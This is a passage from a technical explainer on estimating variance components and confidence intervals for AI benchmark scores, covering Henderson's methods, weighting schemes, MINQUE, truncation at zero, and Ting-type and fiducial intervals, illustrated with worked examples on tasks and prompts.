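Method 2 estimates the fixed effects with one least-squares fit, subtracts them from the scores and applies Method 1 to the adjusted scores, with new coefficients for $\sigma_e^2$ to allow for errors in the adjustment. The model can't include interactions between fixed and random effects, so Method 2 would not work if, for example, multiple choice helped on some tasks more than on others.

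Method 3 allows such interactions. It uses the reduction in the sum of squares, which is the part of $\sum y^2$ that a fitted model accounts for. We fit a model with only the fixed effects, then add the random effects one group at a time and record how much each addition increases the reduction. We can calculate the expected value of each increase from the design.

This requires a least-squares fit for every step, with an unknown for each animal, line or prompt in the model. Van Vleck reports that animal breeders used Method 2 for many years because it needed much less computation. Early in Henderson's career, even the fastest computers could not invert a matrix larger than 300 by 300, according to the University of Guelph's *Charles Roy Henderson*. Today's computers can handle a benchmark with a few hundred prompts without difficulty.

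In a purely nested random model, all three methods give the ANOVA estimator. The only fixed effect is the overall mean, so Method 2 subtracts a constant from every score and then applies Method 1. Method 3 uses the same sums as Method 1. Fitting the overall mean gives a reduction of $N\bar y^2$, which is $Q_{\text{all}}$, adding tasks gives $Q_{\text{task}}$, and adding prompts gives $Q_{\text{prompt}}$. Klonecki and Zontek (1989), in *Variance Components Admissible Estimation from Some Unbalanced Data*, accordingly treat "Henderson's estimators" for nested data as a single set, built from such successive fits.

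### When a benchmark needs Method 3

Suppose that in the running data the first prompt of each task and the second prompt of Task 3 offered multiple-choice answers, while the other four prompts asked for free text. The model got 79 of 100 multiple-choice items right and 36 of 60 free-text items, a difference of 19 percentage points. Part of the difference arises because the easiest task supplied 60 of the 100 multiple-choice responses. Fitting format and tasks together gives a format effect of 12.9 points.

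Answer format is a fixed effect here, because these are the only two formats of interest. Method 1 can't handle it. Method 2 can't either, because its least-squares step includes a separate effect for every prompt. Each prompt has only one format, so the format effect can't be separated from the prompt effects. The same problem arises with languages, since a translated prompt is a new wording that exists in only one language.

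In Method 3, we fit format first, then format and tasks, then prompts. The increases in the sum of squares and their coefficients are:

| Quantity | Value | $\sigma_a^2$ | $\sigma_b^2$ | $\sigma_e^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, after format | 3.219 | 101.33 | 45.90 | 3 |
| Prompts, after format and tasks | 1.071 | 0 | 71.43 | 4 |
| Within prompts | 26.700 | 0 | 0 | 151 |

We solve from the bottom row upwards, as before. The between-prompt variance is $(1.071 - 4 \times 0.1768)/71.43 = 0.0051$, compared with 0.0085 when we ignored format. The between-task variance falls from 0.0291 to 0.0242. So in this example, some of the apparent effect of wording was due to format, and some of Task 3's high score came from its larger share of multiple choice.

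Method 2 would have been enough if the same prompts had been available in both formats and format had shifted every task equally. If each task used a single format, we could treat format as a fixed level above the tasks, as with suites, and the nested calculation would still work.

### The order of fitting

Method 3 can give more than one answer when random effects are crossed. If the same prompts appear with every task, we can fit either tasks or prompts first. With unbalanced data, the two orders give different equations and different estimates, all unbiased. Al-Sarraj and von Rosen point out that it is not clear which set of equations to prefer.

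*Evaluation of variance component estimators based on Henderson's Method* (Al-Sarraj, Qie and Rönnegård, 2011) compared the two orders by simulation, using mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value. In one slightly unbalanced design with 21 observations, the variance being estimated was 0.1. When the other random effect had a variance of 0.01, fitting the effect of interest first gave a mean squared error of 0.081, compared with 0.150 for fitting it last. When the other variance was 2, fitting the effect of interest first gave 3.05 and fitting it last gave 0.14. The better order therefore depends on the other effect's variance, which the analyst doesn't know.

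This ambiguity doesn't arise with nested data. Once a model has a separate effect for every prompt, adding task effects explains no further variation, so only fitting tasks before prompts gives enough equations. But we can still choose how much weight to give to large and small groups.

### Group-level and observation-level averaging

Ben-Moshe and Genesove give closed formulas for two ways of weighting three-level data. In group-level averaging, each prompt counts equally within its task and each task counts equally in the total. Let $\tilde y_i$ be the plain average of the prompt means in task $i$, and $\tilde y$ the plain average of the $\tilde y_i$. The estimators are

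$$\hat\sigma_b^2 = \frac{1}{P-I}\left[\sum_{ij}(\bar y_{ij}-\tilde y_i)^2 - \hat\sigma_e^2\sum_i\frac{J_i-1}{J_i}\sum_j\frac{1}{n_{ij}}\right]$$

$$\hat\sigma_a^2 = \frac{1}{I-1}\sum_i(\tilde y_i-\tilde y)^2 - \frac{\hat\sigma_b^2}{I}\sum_i\frac{1}{J_i} - \frac{\hat\sigma_e^2}{I}\sum_i\frac{1}{J_i^2}\sum_j\frac{1}{n_{ij}}$$

Each formula starts with the spread of some averages and subtracts the noise in them. The estimate of $\sigma_e^2$ is the within-prompt mean square, as in ANOVA. The paper assumes at least three units in every group, but these two formulas also work for tasks with two prompts.

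Observation-level averaging uses the ordinary task means $\bar y_i$ and the pooled mean $\bar y$. Writing $q_i = \sum_j n_{ij}^2/n_i^2$, the estimators are

$$\hat\sigma_b^2 = \frac{\sum_{ij}(\bar y_{ij}-\bar y_i)^2 - \hat\sigma_e^2\sum_{ij}\left(\frac{1}{n_{ij}}-\frac{1}{n_i}\right)}{\sum_{ij}\left(1-\frac{2n_{ij}}{n_i}+q_i\right)}$$

$$\hat\sigma_a^2 = \frac{\sum_i(\bar y_i-\bar y)^2 - \hat\sigma_b^2 D - \hat\sigma_e^2\sum_i\left(\frac{1}{n_i}-\frac{1}{N}\right)}{\sum_i\left(1-\frac{2n_i}{N}+\sum_m\frac{n_m^2}{N^2}\right)}$$

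$$D = \sum_i\left[\left(1-\frac{n_i}{N}\right)^2 q_i + \sum_{m\neq i}\frac{n_m^2}{N^2}\,q_m\right]$$

In the running data, $D$ is 1.5625 and the two denominators are 5.125 and 3.375. The results differ from each other and from the ANOVA estimates:

| Estimator | Between tasks | Between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ANOVA | 0.0291 | 0.0085 |
| Group-level | 0.0241 | 0.0105 |
| Observation-level | 0.0331 | 0.0103 |

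The between-prompt estimates differ because the methods weight the tasks differently. Taken alone, the four tasks give between-prompt variances of about 0.011, 0.002, 0.005 and 0.027. ANOVA gives 56% of the weight to Task 3, which has half of all the responses, and 11% to Task 4. Group-level averaging gives Task 3 40% and Task 4 20%. Wording seemed to matter most in Task 4, with scores of 40% and 70%, so giving that task more weight raises the estimate.

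To estimate the between-task variance, group-level averaging starts from a smaller spread than ANOVA (0.0351 instead of 0.0380 on the same scale) and subtracts more noise (0.0110 instead of 0.0089). The spread is smaller mainly because Task 3's mean falls from 0.85 to 0.833 when its prompts count equally. The noise is larger because the small tasks, whose means are noisier, count as much as the large ones.

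### Matching the weights to the reported mean

As with the means, the choice of weights affects only precision if task size is unrelated to difficulty. Otherwise, the three estimators estimate different quantities, so the weights should match those used for the reported mean.

Group-level averaging suits a score in which every task counts equally. It also suits comparisons between versions of a benchmark. As Ben-Moshe and Genesove note, changes in group sizes would otherwise change the weights on the same group effects.

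The ANOVA estimator is a closer match for the pooled mean than observation-level averaging, which Ben-Moshe and Genesove recommend. Their formula uses each task's distance from the pooled mean, which large tasks dominate, but then weights the squared distances equally. In the earlier example of a very large benchmark whose easy tasks have four times as many responses as its hard ones, group-level averaging converges to 0.0225, the variance if every task counts once, and ANOVA converges to 0.0144, the variance if every response counts once. The observation-level formula converges to 0.0306, which is neither of these variances.

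### Why no estimator is always the most precise

The difference between the ANOVA and group-level estimates has an expected value of zero under the nested model, so adding any fixed multiple of it to either estimate gives another unbiased estimate. In the running data, the two between-task estimates differ by 0.0050, so $0.0241 + 0.0050\lambda$ is an unbiased estimate for every $\lambda$ chosen in advance. In a balanced design the difference is always zero, so every $\lambda$ gives the same estimate.

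To choose among unbiased estimators, we might look for the one with the smallest variance. Any quadratic estimator can be written as $\mathbf{y}^\top\mathbf{A}\mathbf{y}$, where $\mathbf{y}$ holds the scores and $\mathbf{A}$ is a matrix of weights. If the scores are normal and changes in the fixed effects don't affect the estimate, its variance is

$$\text{Var}(\mathbf{y}^\top\mathbf{A}\mathbf{y}) = 2\,\text{trace}(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{V}\mathbf{A}\mathbf{V})$$

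The matrix $\mathbf{V}$ contains the variances and covariances of the scores, so it depends on the components we want to estimate. Except in a balanced nested design, where the same $\mathbf{A}$ is best whatever the components are, the best $\mathbf{A}$ generally depends on them too.

Data with one level of groups show why. The mean of a group with $n_i$ responses has variance $\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2/n_i$. If nearly all of this variance comes from $\sigma_a^2$, the group means are about equally informative and should have equal weights, but if nearly all of it comes from $\sigma_e^2/n_i$, the means of larger groups are more informative and should have more weight.

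Laboratories face the same choice when several of them measure the same material and want to know how much results vary between laboratories. Yasui and Ojima (2015), in *A Synthesized Estimator in Unbalanced Nested Designs with Two Stages*, compared the ANOVA estimator with an alternative based on the plain average of the laboratory means, which is group-level averaging for two levels. In one of their designs, eight laboratories made two measurements each and two made seven. With $\sigma_e^2$ set to 1, the variances of the estimators were:

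| True between-laboratory variance | ANOVA | Equal weights | Weighted combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.097 | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.476 | 0.444 |
| 4 | 5.46 | 4.38 | 4.33 |

The last column shows their own proposal, a combination of the two estimators with the weight that minimises its variance. That weight depends on the unknown components, so they start with a guess and repeat the calculation until the result stops changing. The combination could never have a higher variance than either estimator if it used the true weight, but it can with an estimated one. In a nearly balanced design with ten laboratories and a true variance of 0.25, the combination's variance was 0.106, compared with 0.087 for ANOVA. The estimated weight also introduced a small bias in several designs.

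Benchmarks usually have many more responses per group than these laboratories had measurements. In the running data, each task has at least 20 responses, so although $\sigma_e^2$ is about six times $\sigma_a^2$, which would by itself favour ANOVA, the response noise in a task mean has a variance of at most 0.009, well below the between-task variance of about 0.029. The noise in a prompt mean often has a variance as large as the between-prompt variance. If the ANOVA estimates were the true components and the effects were normal, ANOVA's between-prompt estimate would have a variance about 20% smaller than the group-level estimate's, and its between-task estimate would have one about 7% larger.

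A sensible compromise for the equal-task mean of 0.625 is therefore to use the ANOVA estimate for prompts but weight the four task means equally. The variance of these means is 0.0375, and subtracting the prompt and response noise gives a between-task variance estimate of $0.0375 - 0.469 \times 0.0085 - 0.0344 \times 0.1768 = 0.0274$, where 0.469 is the average of the $q_i$ and 0.0344 is the average of $1/n_i$. This estimate is also unbiased under the nested model.

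### MINQUE and MIVQUE

In the early 1970s, C. R. Rao proposed a more systematic way to choose the weights. The analyst guesses the variance components, uses them to build a provisional $\mathbf{V}$, and finds the unbiased estimator that would be best if the guesses were right. In minimum variance quadratic unbiased estimation (MIVQUE), "best" means having the smallest variance when the data are normal.

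Minimum norm quadratic unbiased estimation (MINQUE) does not require normality. If we could observe the random effects directly, we would estimate each component by averaging the squares of its effects. MINQUE uses the $\mathbf{A}$ that is closest, in a matrix norm, to the matrix this ideal estimator would use. For normal data, MINQUE and MIVQUE give the same estimator when they start from the same guesses.

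A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided that the guess doesn't come from the data. The simplest guess is that only responses vary, with $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ both zero. In the running data, this gives a between-task variance of 0.0284 and a between-prompt variance of 0.0096, which is another unbiased answer. If we instead use each answer as the next guess until the answers stop changing, and no estimate goes negative, we get the REML estimate.

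Klonecki and Zontek proved that Henderson's estimators are inadmissible among unbiased estimators when nested data are unbalanced. That is, some other unbiased estimator has a total squared error at least as small for every set of true components, and smaller for some. The proof doesn't show how large the improvement is. Without prior information about the components, they recommend an admissible estimator whose formulas match group-level averaging. If there is prior information, they suggest MINQUE or another admissible estimator that uses it.

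They also found that giving up unbiasedness can reduce the error much further. In their example, with 25 readings, one biased estimator had a smaller mean squared error than any unbiased estimator could achieve, whatever the true components. Al-Sarraj and colleagues found similar gains by modifying Method 3. In a balanced design with only two groups and a true variance of 5, the modification shrank the estimate to roughly a third, which reduced the mean squared error from 56.1 to 17.5. That may help when estimating the variance itself, but it is dangerous for error bars, because a between-task variance that is too small on average makes them too narrow.

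### A sequential estimator for many measurements

In *Method of Moments Estimation of High-Dimensional Covariance Using a Parametric Model*, Johnstone, Wu and Xie (2026) extend the moment approach to data with many measurements on each unit, such as the activity of thousands of genes in each plant. Each level then has a covariance matrix instead of a single variance. They describe the eigenvalues of each matrix (its variances along uncorrelated directions) with a few parameters. As in nested ANOVA, they estimate the lowest level first and use the result to solve for the level above.

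They prove that these estimates converge to the true values. They also prove a central limit theorem: after a correction for bias, the errors approach a normal distribution, which gives approximate standard errors. The theorem requires the number of groups at every level and the number of measurements per unit to grow together, so it gives no guarantee for a benchmark with four tasks and one score per response.

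Unequal group sizes also complicate the central limit theorem for the level-by-level method, which requires quantities at different levels that are independent of one another. In a balanced design, the usual differences between successive fits are independent. In an unbalanced design with three or more levels, Johnstone and colleagues have to search for independent combinations of the data, and for some designs the search leaves no usable combination at one of the levels.

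## How uncertain are the variance estimates themselves?

When we grouped the tasks into suites, the running data gave an estimated between-suite variance of −0.008. Estimates at the other levels can also be negative. The prompt estimate, for example, is negative whenever the prompt mean square is smaller than the within-prompt mean square. Negative estimates occur often when there are few groups, and for a balanced design we can calculate how often.

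### How often an estimate is negative

The F distribution used for significance tests also gives this probability. For balanced, normal data, the ratio of two neighbouring mean squares follows it after division by the ratio of their expected values. Mondal and Patra (2026), in *Estimating ratio of variance components in a balanced one-way random effect model*, give this result for one level of groups, and it also holds for a balanced nested design. The between-task estimate is therefore negative with probability

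$$P\left(F_{\nu_1,\nu_2} < \frac{E[MS_{\text{prompt}}]}{E[MS_{\text{task}}]}\right)$$

where $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are the degrees of freedom for tasks and prompts.

Variance estimates from a small benchmark can be negative even when the true variances are positive. In a benchmark with four tasks, two prompts per task and 20 responses per prompt, if the true variances were 0.03 between tasks, 0.01 between prompts and 0.18 within prompts, close to the estimates from the running data, the expected mean squares would be $0.18 + 20 \times 0.01 = 0.38$ for prompts and $0.38 + 40 \times 0.03 = 1.58$ for tasks. The between-task estimate is negative when an F variable with 3 and 4 degrees of freedom falls below 0.38/1.58, or 0.24, which happens 14% of the time. The between-prompt estimate is negative when an F variable with 4 and 152 degrees of freedom falls below 0.18/0.38, or 0.47, which happens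 about a quarter of the time.

The estimate of between-task variance would be negative 29% of the time if the true variance were 0.01, and 52% of the time if it were zero. Doubling the number of tasks to eight would reduce the original 14% chance of a negative estimate to 4%. Unbalanced data with one level of groups behave similarly. *On the Probability of the Estimate of Variance Components that is Negative* found by theory and simulation that negative estimates become rarer with more groups, larger samples and a higher correlation within groups. In most cases, the ANOVA estimator produced negative estimates less often than the alternatives did.

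CRAN's guide to the VCA package lists causes other than chance, including outliers and a model that doesn't match the structure of the data. The model would not match if, for example, a prompt's author deliberately balanced easy items against hard ones. The prompt means would then vary less than they would with independent items, and the between-prompt estimate would tend to be too low.

A negative estimate is also only weak evidence that the true variance is small. The between-suite estimate depends on a single difference between two suites, which can have similar averages by chance even if suites in general differ a lot.

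### What truncating at zero does

Replacing a negative estimate with zero always brings it closer to the true variance, so truncation reduces the average squared error. But it also biases the estimator upward, because negative estimates no longer offset the high ones. In the balanced example, if the true between-task variance were zero, the truncated estimate would average 0.0038, equivalent to a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. If the true variance were 0.03, the average would be 0.0309, a bias of only 3%.

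The bias matters most when someone averages many small estimates. If a team estimated the between-prompt variance on 50 benchmarks where wording had no effect, the average of the truncated estimates would be positive, even though the average of the raw estimates would be close to zero. It is therefore better to keep the negative values until after averaging.

Truncation also raises the total. With suites included, the four estimated variances in the running data sum to 0.212, or to 0.220 if the negative one is set to zero. *Variance Component Analysis*, the manual for the VCA package (Schuetzenmeister and Dufey, 2025), describes the larger total as conservative. The package keeps the negative estimate if `NegVC=TRUE`.

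Mondal and Patra study estimators of the ratio of the expected between-group mean square to the expected within-group mean square. With four groups of 40 responses each, the multiple of the observed ratio that minimizes relative squared error is 41% below the unbiased multiple. Accepting this much shrinkage to reduce error could make error bars too narrow, as with the modified Henderson estimators.

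### Standard errors of the estimates

A mean square with $\nu$ degrees of freedom that follows a scaled chi-squared distribution has variance $2E[MS]^2/\nu$. Each ANOVA estimate is a weighted sum of mean squares. In the running data,

$$\hat\sigma_b^2 = \frac{MS_{\text{prompt}} - MS_{\text{within}}}{18}, \qquad \hat\sigma_a^2 = \frac{MS_{\text{task}} - 0.880\,MS_{\text{prompt}} - 0.120\,MS_{\text{within}}}{35}$$

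If we treat the mean squares as independent, their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its weight. Using the observed mean squares in place of their expected values gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat\sigma_a^2) \approx \frac{1}{35^2}\left[\frac{2(1.331)^2}{3} + 0.880^2\,\frac{2(0.330)^2}{5} + 0.120^2\,\frac{2(0.1768)^2}{151}\right] = 0.00099$$

The standard error is the square root, about 0.031, which is larger than the estimate of 0.029. For prompts, the same calculation gives a standard error of 0.012, which is also larger than the estimate of 0.0085.

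The mean squares are not exactly independent or chi-squared here, because the design is unbalanced. An exact calculation for normal data starts from the variances and covariances of the sums of squares. In matrix form, it is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\boldsymbol\sigma}^2) = \mathbf{C}^{-1}\,\text{Var}(\mathbf{s})\,(\mathbf{C}^{-1})^\top$$

where $\mathbf{s}$ holds the sums of squares and $\mathbf{C}$ holds the coefficients that link their expected values to the variance components. According to Schuetzenmeister and Dufey, this is the default calculation in VCA. With the estimated components as the true values, it raises the standard error for tasks to 0.034 and leaves the one for prompts at 0.012. The simpler formula is therefore adequate for these data, though slightly optimistic about tasks.

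Nearly all the uncertainty in the between-task variance estimate (97% of its sampling variance under the simpler formula) comes from the task mean square, which has three degrees of freedom. Unlimited responses to the same nine prompts would reduce the standard error only to about 0.027.

### From standard errors to intervals

The most familiar interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It runs from −0.033 to 0.091 for tasks and from −0.014 to 0.031 for prompts, and analysts usually replace the negative limits with zero. VCA reports limits of this kind with `VCAinference(fit, VarVC=TRUE)`.

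With few groups, these upper limits are too low. Suppose there are four tasks with normal effects, and so many prompts and responses that noise in the task means is negligible. The standard error is then $\sqrt{2/3}$ times the estimate, and the upper limit is 2.6 times the estimate. The nominal 95% interval misses the true variance whenever the estimate is less than 38% of it. This happens in 24% of samples, so coverage is only 76%. With 57 tasks, the number of subjects in MMLU, coverage would be about 93%. Coverage is poor in small samples because a low estimate also produces a small standard error, which makes the interval narrowest when the estimate is furthest below the true variance.

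An interval for a variance should therefore extend further above the estimate than below it. If the within-prompt errors are normal, the within-prompt variance has an exact interval. The within-prompt sum of squares, 26.7, divided by $\sigma_e^2$ has a chi-squared distribution with 151 degrees of freedom. Dividing 26.7 by the upper and lower 2.5% points (186.9 and 118.9) gives a 95% interval of 0.143 to 0.225. But the other two components are differences between expected mean squares, and these differences generally have no exact interval of this kind.

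### Satterthwaite's approximation

Satterthwaite's method treats the estimate itself as a scaled chi-squared variable. The steps are:

1. Choose the degrees of freedom that reproduce the estimated variance, $\nu = 2(\hat\sigma^2)^2/\text{Var}(\hat\sigma^2)$. For tasks this is $2 \times 0.0291^2/0.00099$, or about 1.7.
2. Find the lower and upper 2.5% points of the chi-squared distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom, here about 0.025 and 6.8.
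3. Divide $\nu\hat\sigma^2$ by each of them.

The interval for the between-task variance is 0.007 to 1.97. The upper limit is impossible, since a score between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. The between-prompt variance estimate has only 1.1 effective degrees of freedom, and its interval is 0.002 to 5.7.

Schuetzenmeister and Dufey describe this method as conservative, with the advantage that its lower limits are never negative. But when the estimate is positive, the lower limit is always above zero, so the interval excludes zero even if wording has no effect. In the running data, the F test for prompts gave a p-value of about 0.10, which doesn't rule out a prompt variance of zero. The approximation works better for sums of variances than for differences, because a sum is always positive and usually has more effective degrees of freedom.

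### Intervals of the Ting type

In 1990, Ting and colleagues published a method designed for differences. It calculates the distances to the lower and upper limits separately. Write $M_1$ for the prompt mean square, with $\nu_1 = 5$, and $M_2$ for the within-prompt mean square, with $\nu_2 = 151$. The limits for the between-prompt variance are

$$L = \hat\sigma_b^2 - \frac{1}{c_1}\sqrt{G_1^2M_1^2 + H_2^2M_2^2 + G_{12}M_1M_2}$$

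$$U = \hat\sigma_b^2 + \frac{1}{c_1}\sqrt{H_1^2M_1^2 + G_2^2M_2^2 + H_{12}M_1M_2}$$

The constants $G$ and $H$ describe how far an exact chi-squared interval for each expected mean square extends below and above the observed value:

$$G_i = 1 - \frac{\nu_i}{\chi^2_{0.975,\,\nu_i}}, \qquad H_i = \frac{\nu_i}{\chi^2_{0.025,\,\nu_i}} - 1$$

The subscripts 0.975 and 0.025 give the probability below each chi-squared value. With five degrees of freedom, $G_1$ is 0.61 and $H_1$ is 5.02, so the expected mean square might be 61% smaller than the observed one or about six times as large. The lower limit for the difference uses $G_1$ and $H_2$, because the difference is smallest when $M_1$ is an overestimate and $M_2$ an underestimate.

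The cross terms are

$$G_{12} = \frac{(F_U-1)^2 - G_1^2F_U^2 - H_2^2}{F_U}, \qquad H_{12} = \frac{(1-F_L)^2 - H_1^2F_L^2 - G_2^2}{F_L}$$

where $F_U$ and $F_L$ are the upper and lower 2.5% points of the F distribution with $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ degrees of freedom. These terms link the interval to the F test. The lower limit is exactly zero when $M_1/M_2$ equals $F_U$, which is 2.65 here. The observed ratio is 1.87, so the lower limit is negative and we set it to zero. The upper limit is 0.10, equivalent to a standard deviation of 32 percentage points between prompts. For tasks, the same method with three mean squares gives 0 to 0.52.

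### Unweighted sums of squares

The Ting formulas assume balanced data. Hernandez, Burdick and Birch (1992) proposed confidence intervals for the variances at the top and middle levels of an unbalanced nested design in *Confidence Intervals and Tests of Hypotheses on Variance Components*. Their unweighted-sums-of-squares interval gives each group mean equal weight and then uses the balanced formulas.

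In the running data, the combined variance of the prompt means within tasks is 0.0223. Each of the four tasks has its own noise level, and multiplying the combined variance by 15 makes the noise contribute $\sigma_e^2$ on average. The product, 0.335, replaces the prompt mean square of 0.330, and 15 replaces $c_1 = 18$. The interval for the prompt variance is now computed from the group-level estimate of 0.0105 instead of the ANOVA estimate, and it runs from 0 to 0.12. The interval for the task variance runs from 0 to 0.48.

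The chi-squared approximation behind this interval is less accurate when most of the variation in the group means is noise, because the means of small groups are then much noisier than the others.

Hernandez and colleagues found in simulations that their intervals generally kept the stated coverage, even in very unbalanced designs. A lower limit above zero also indicates that the top-level groups differ, and this test did better than earlier approximate ones.

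### Generalized and fiducial intervals

A generalized interval replaces these formulas with simulation. For each mean square, we draw a random chi-squared value $U$ with that mean square's degrees of freedom $\nu$ and calculate $\nu\,MS/U$ as a possible value of the expected mean square. We then solve for the variance components in the usual way. We repeat this thousands of times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each component as its limits, replacing negative values with zero. For the running example, if we treat the ANOVA mean squares as independent chi-squared variables, this gives roughly the same limits as the Ting method.

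| Method | Between tasks | Between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0 to 0.091 | 0 to 0.031 |
| Satterthwaite | 0.007 to 1.97 | 0.002 to 5.7 |
| Ting type | 0 to 0.52 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Unweighted sums of squares | 0 to 0.48 | 0 to 0.12 |
| Generalized | 0 to 0.52 | 0 to 0.10 |

All the methods except the normal approximation give an upper limit for the between-task variance that exceeds 0.25, the maximum possible for scores between 0 and 1. Capping the limits at 0.25 would leave intervals that run from no differences between tasks to the largest possible differences. The observed scores of 40% to 85% rule out a variance of 0.25, which would require the model to get every item right on half the tasks and every item wrong on the rest. The normal model can't use this information because it treats scores as unbounded.

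Fiducial intervals rest on an idea of Fisher's, which *Generalized Fiducial Inference for Normal Linear Mixed Models* (Cisewski and Hannig, 2012) illustrates with a single measurement. Suppose $y = \mu + Z$, where $Z$ is a standard normal error, and we observe $y = 4.8$. Then $\mu = 4.8 - Z$. We don't know $Z$, but we know its distribution, so we can give $\mu$ a normal distribution with mean 4.8 and standard deviation 1. Unlike a Bayesian analysis, this argument needs no prior distribution.

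For grouped data, there are usually more equations than unknowns. In *Fiducial Intervals for Variance Components*, E, Hannig and Iyer (2008) handle unbalanced data with one level of groups by first reducing the scores to independent sums of squares. Each sum equals a chi-squared variable multiplied by a known combination of the between-group and within-group variances. Any two of these equations determine the two variances, and the rest restrict which random draws are compatible with the data. E and colleagues proved that, under conditions on the design, coverage approaches the stated level as the sample grows.

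That reduction is usually unavailable with three or more variance components. Cisewski and Hannig instead draw the random effects as standard normal variables and keep only draws for which some values of the mean and variances would reproduce the data. Since no draw reproduces a continuous measurement exactly, they replace each measurement with a narrow interval, such as the range of values that round to it. Their algorithm adds observations one at a time, weights each surviving draw, and periodically replaces low-weight draws with altered copies of higher-weight ones. Their simulations suggest that coverage is correct in large samples, but they leave a proof for models with more components to future work.

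### Which intervals kept their coverage?

Cisewski and Hannig compared the methods on five nested designs with 12 to 24 observations. The designs had three to six top-level groups, and four of the five were unbalanced. For each design, they tried five sets of true variances, including one where the middle level had seven times the variance of the lowest level and one with that ratio reversed. They generated 2,000 normally distributed data sets for each combination and counted how often the 95% intervals contained the true values.

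The Ting-type and unweighted intervals kept close to 95% coverage. The fiducial intervals tended to cover more than 95% of the time, yet their average length was similar or shorter. Four Bayesian versions, which differed in their priors, also tended to cover too often, and their intervals were longer. H-likelihood, an extension of likelihood methods to unobserved random effects, performed worst. Its intervals were the longest on average but still covered the true values less than 95% of the time.

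The Ting-type and unweighted intervals performed well except in a design with five top-level groups, where one group had two subgroups and the others had one each. Only the difference between those two subgroups gives direct information about the middle-level variance, so there was one degree of freedom. For that variance, these two methods gave much longer intervals than the Bayesian and fiducial methods.

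This happens because the chi-squared constants put the upper limit for an expected mean square at about 6 times the observed value with five degrees of freedom, 14 times with three, and more than 1,000 times with one. The fiducial and Bayesian methods probably avoided this because they use all the data together. Large differences between subgroups would also spread out the top-level means, so those means put some limit on the middle-level variance. In the Bayesian versions, the priors also helped.

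A benchmark could easily have this design, for example if only one task has a second wording. The interval for the between-prompt variance would then be nearly useless, even with thousands of responses.

The simulated designs have far fewer total observations than most benchmarks, but a similar number of top-level groups to the running data, which has four tasks. The results therefore support the Ting-type and unweighted intervals over the normal approximation if the effects are roughly normal.

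### The mouse data

Cisewski and Hannig also applied the methods to the 160 blood-pH readings that Stein analysed. To check coverage, they simulated 2,000 data sets, using the REML estimates (8.90 between dams and 2.65 between litters) as the true values.

| Method | Between dams | Coverage | Between litters | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 2.30 to 28.56 | 95.3% | 0 to 11.56 | 96.1% |
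| Ting type | 1.94 to 26.23 | 95.0% | 0 to 11.26 | 96.4% |
| Fiducial | 1.53 to 26.67 | 94.7% | 0.19 to 10.54 | 97.4% |

The Bayesian intervals were similar, with upper limits of 30 to 31 for dams and about 12 for litters. They covered the true litter variance about 98% of the time, mainly because the upper limits were too high. One-sided 95% upper limits exceeded the true litter variance more than 99% of the time.

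The methods agree well when there are 15 top-level groups, but the intervals are still wide. The upper limits for dams are about three times the estimate and more than ten times the lower limits. The running data have the same number of observations, but their intervals are much wider because they have only four tasks.

Estimates of between-group variance can be similarly uncertain even in a standard, balanced laboratory design with 20 groups. In an example from CRAN's guide, a laboratory takes two readings in each of two runs on each of 20 days. The estimated between-day variance is 12.2, with a normal-approximation interval from 0 to 25.7.

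### Scores that are not normal

All these intervals assume normal data, but benchmark responses are scored 0 or 1. *Asymptotic Normality of the Anova Estimates of Components of Variance* (Westfall, 1986) shows that, under mild conditions, the suitably scaled ANOVA estimates approach a joint normal distribution as an unbalanced nested design grows, even if the effects and errors are not normal. This holds even when some of the variances above the lowest level are zero, as when prompt wording makes no difference. In that case, however, the result does not apply to estimates truncated at zero, because about half of them would be exactly zero.

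But more responses alone are not enough. *REML Estimation* (Jiang, 1996) shows that, for balanced designs, the error in each variance component shrinks with the square root of the number of levels of its own factor, which for the between-task variance is the number of tasks. Even with normal effects, a variance estimated from four tasks has a strongly skewed distribution, so Westfall's result helps little with the running data.

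The limiting distribution also has a different variance from the one that normal theory gives. Jiang's formula includes the kurtosis of the effects and errors, which measures how much of their variance comes from extreme values. With many tasks and little noise in the task means, the variance of the between-task estimate is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat\sigma_a^2) \approx \frac{\sigma_a^4(2 + \kappa_a)}{I}$$

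where $\kappa_a$ is the excess kurtosis, the amount by which the kurtosis of the task effects exceeds that of a normal distribution. For normal effects it is zero, and the formula matches the earlier one. More tasks make the estimate more precise, but they don't correct a standard error that leaves out $\kappa_a$.

This could matter for a benchmark on which a model does well on nearly every task. Suppose its true success rate is 95% on nine-tenths of tasks and 30% on the rest. The excess kurtosis is then 5.1, so the true standard error is 1.9 times the normal-theory one. A nominal 95% interval based on chi-squared distributions would cover the true variance about 70% of the time, even with thousands of tasks. If half the tasks had one success rate and half another, the excess kurtosis would be −2 and the interval would be too wide.

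At the response level, the non-normality is easier to handle. For a prompt with success rate $p$, the excess kurtosis of the scores is $(1 - 6p(1-p))/(p(1-p))$, which is negative for rates between about 21% and 79% and positive outside that range. At a rate of 95%, it is about 15. In the running data, the standard error of the within-prompt variance is about 0.017 if we account for the scores being 0 or 1, compared with 0.020 under normality. The difference hardly affects the intervals for the other components, because the within-prompt mean square contributes little to their uncertainty.

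The kurtosis of the task effects is the harder problem because we have to estimate it from the tasks themselves. Ben-Moshe and Genesove give unbiased formulas for the fourth moment, which determines kurtosis, but only for data with one level of groups. For prompts nested in tasks, they give formulas only up to the third moment, which measures skewness. Any estimate of kurtosis from four tasks would be too noisy to correct the intervals. With several dozen tasks, a plot of the task means would at least show whether a small group of tasks has very low scores, in which case the normal-theory intervals are probably too narrow.

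## How do the estimates become an error bar on the score?

The variance components describe how single scores vary. To get an error bar on their average, we put the estimated components into the formula for the variance of the mean. We then choose a critical value that allows for the uncertainty in estimating that variance from only a few tasks. The resulting interval is for the mean score across the wider domain of tasks.

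### From components to a t interval

The pooled mean and the equal-task mean are both weighted averages of the task means. The weights $w_i$ are $n_i/N$ for the pooled mean and $1/I$ for the equal-task mean. In either case, the estimated variance is

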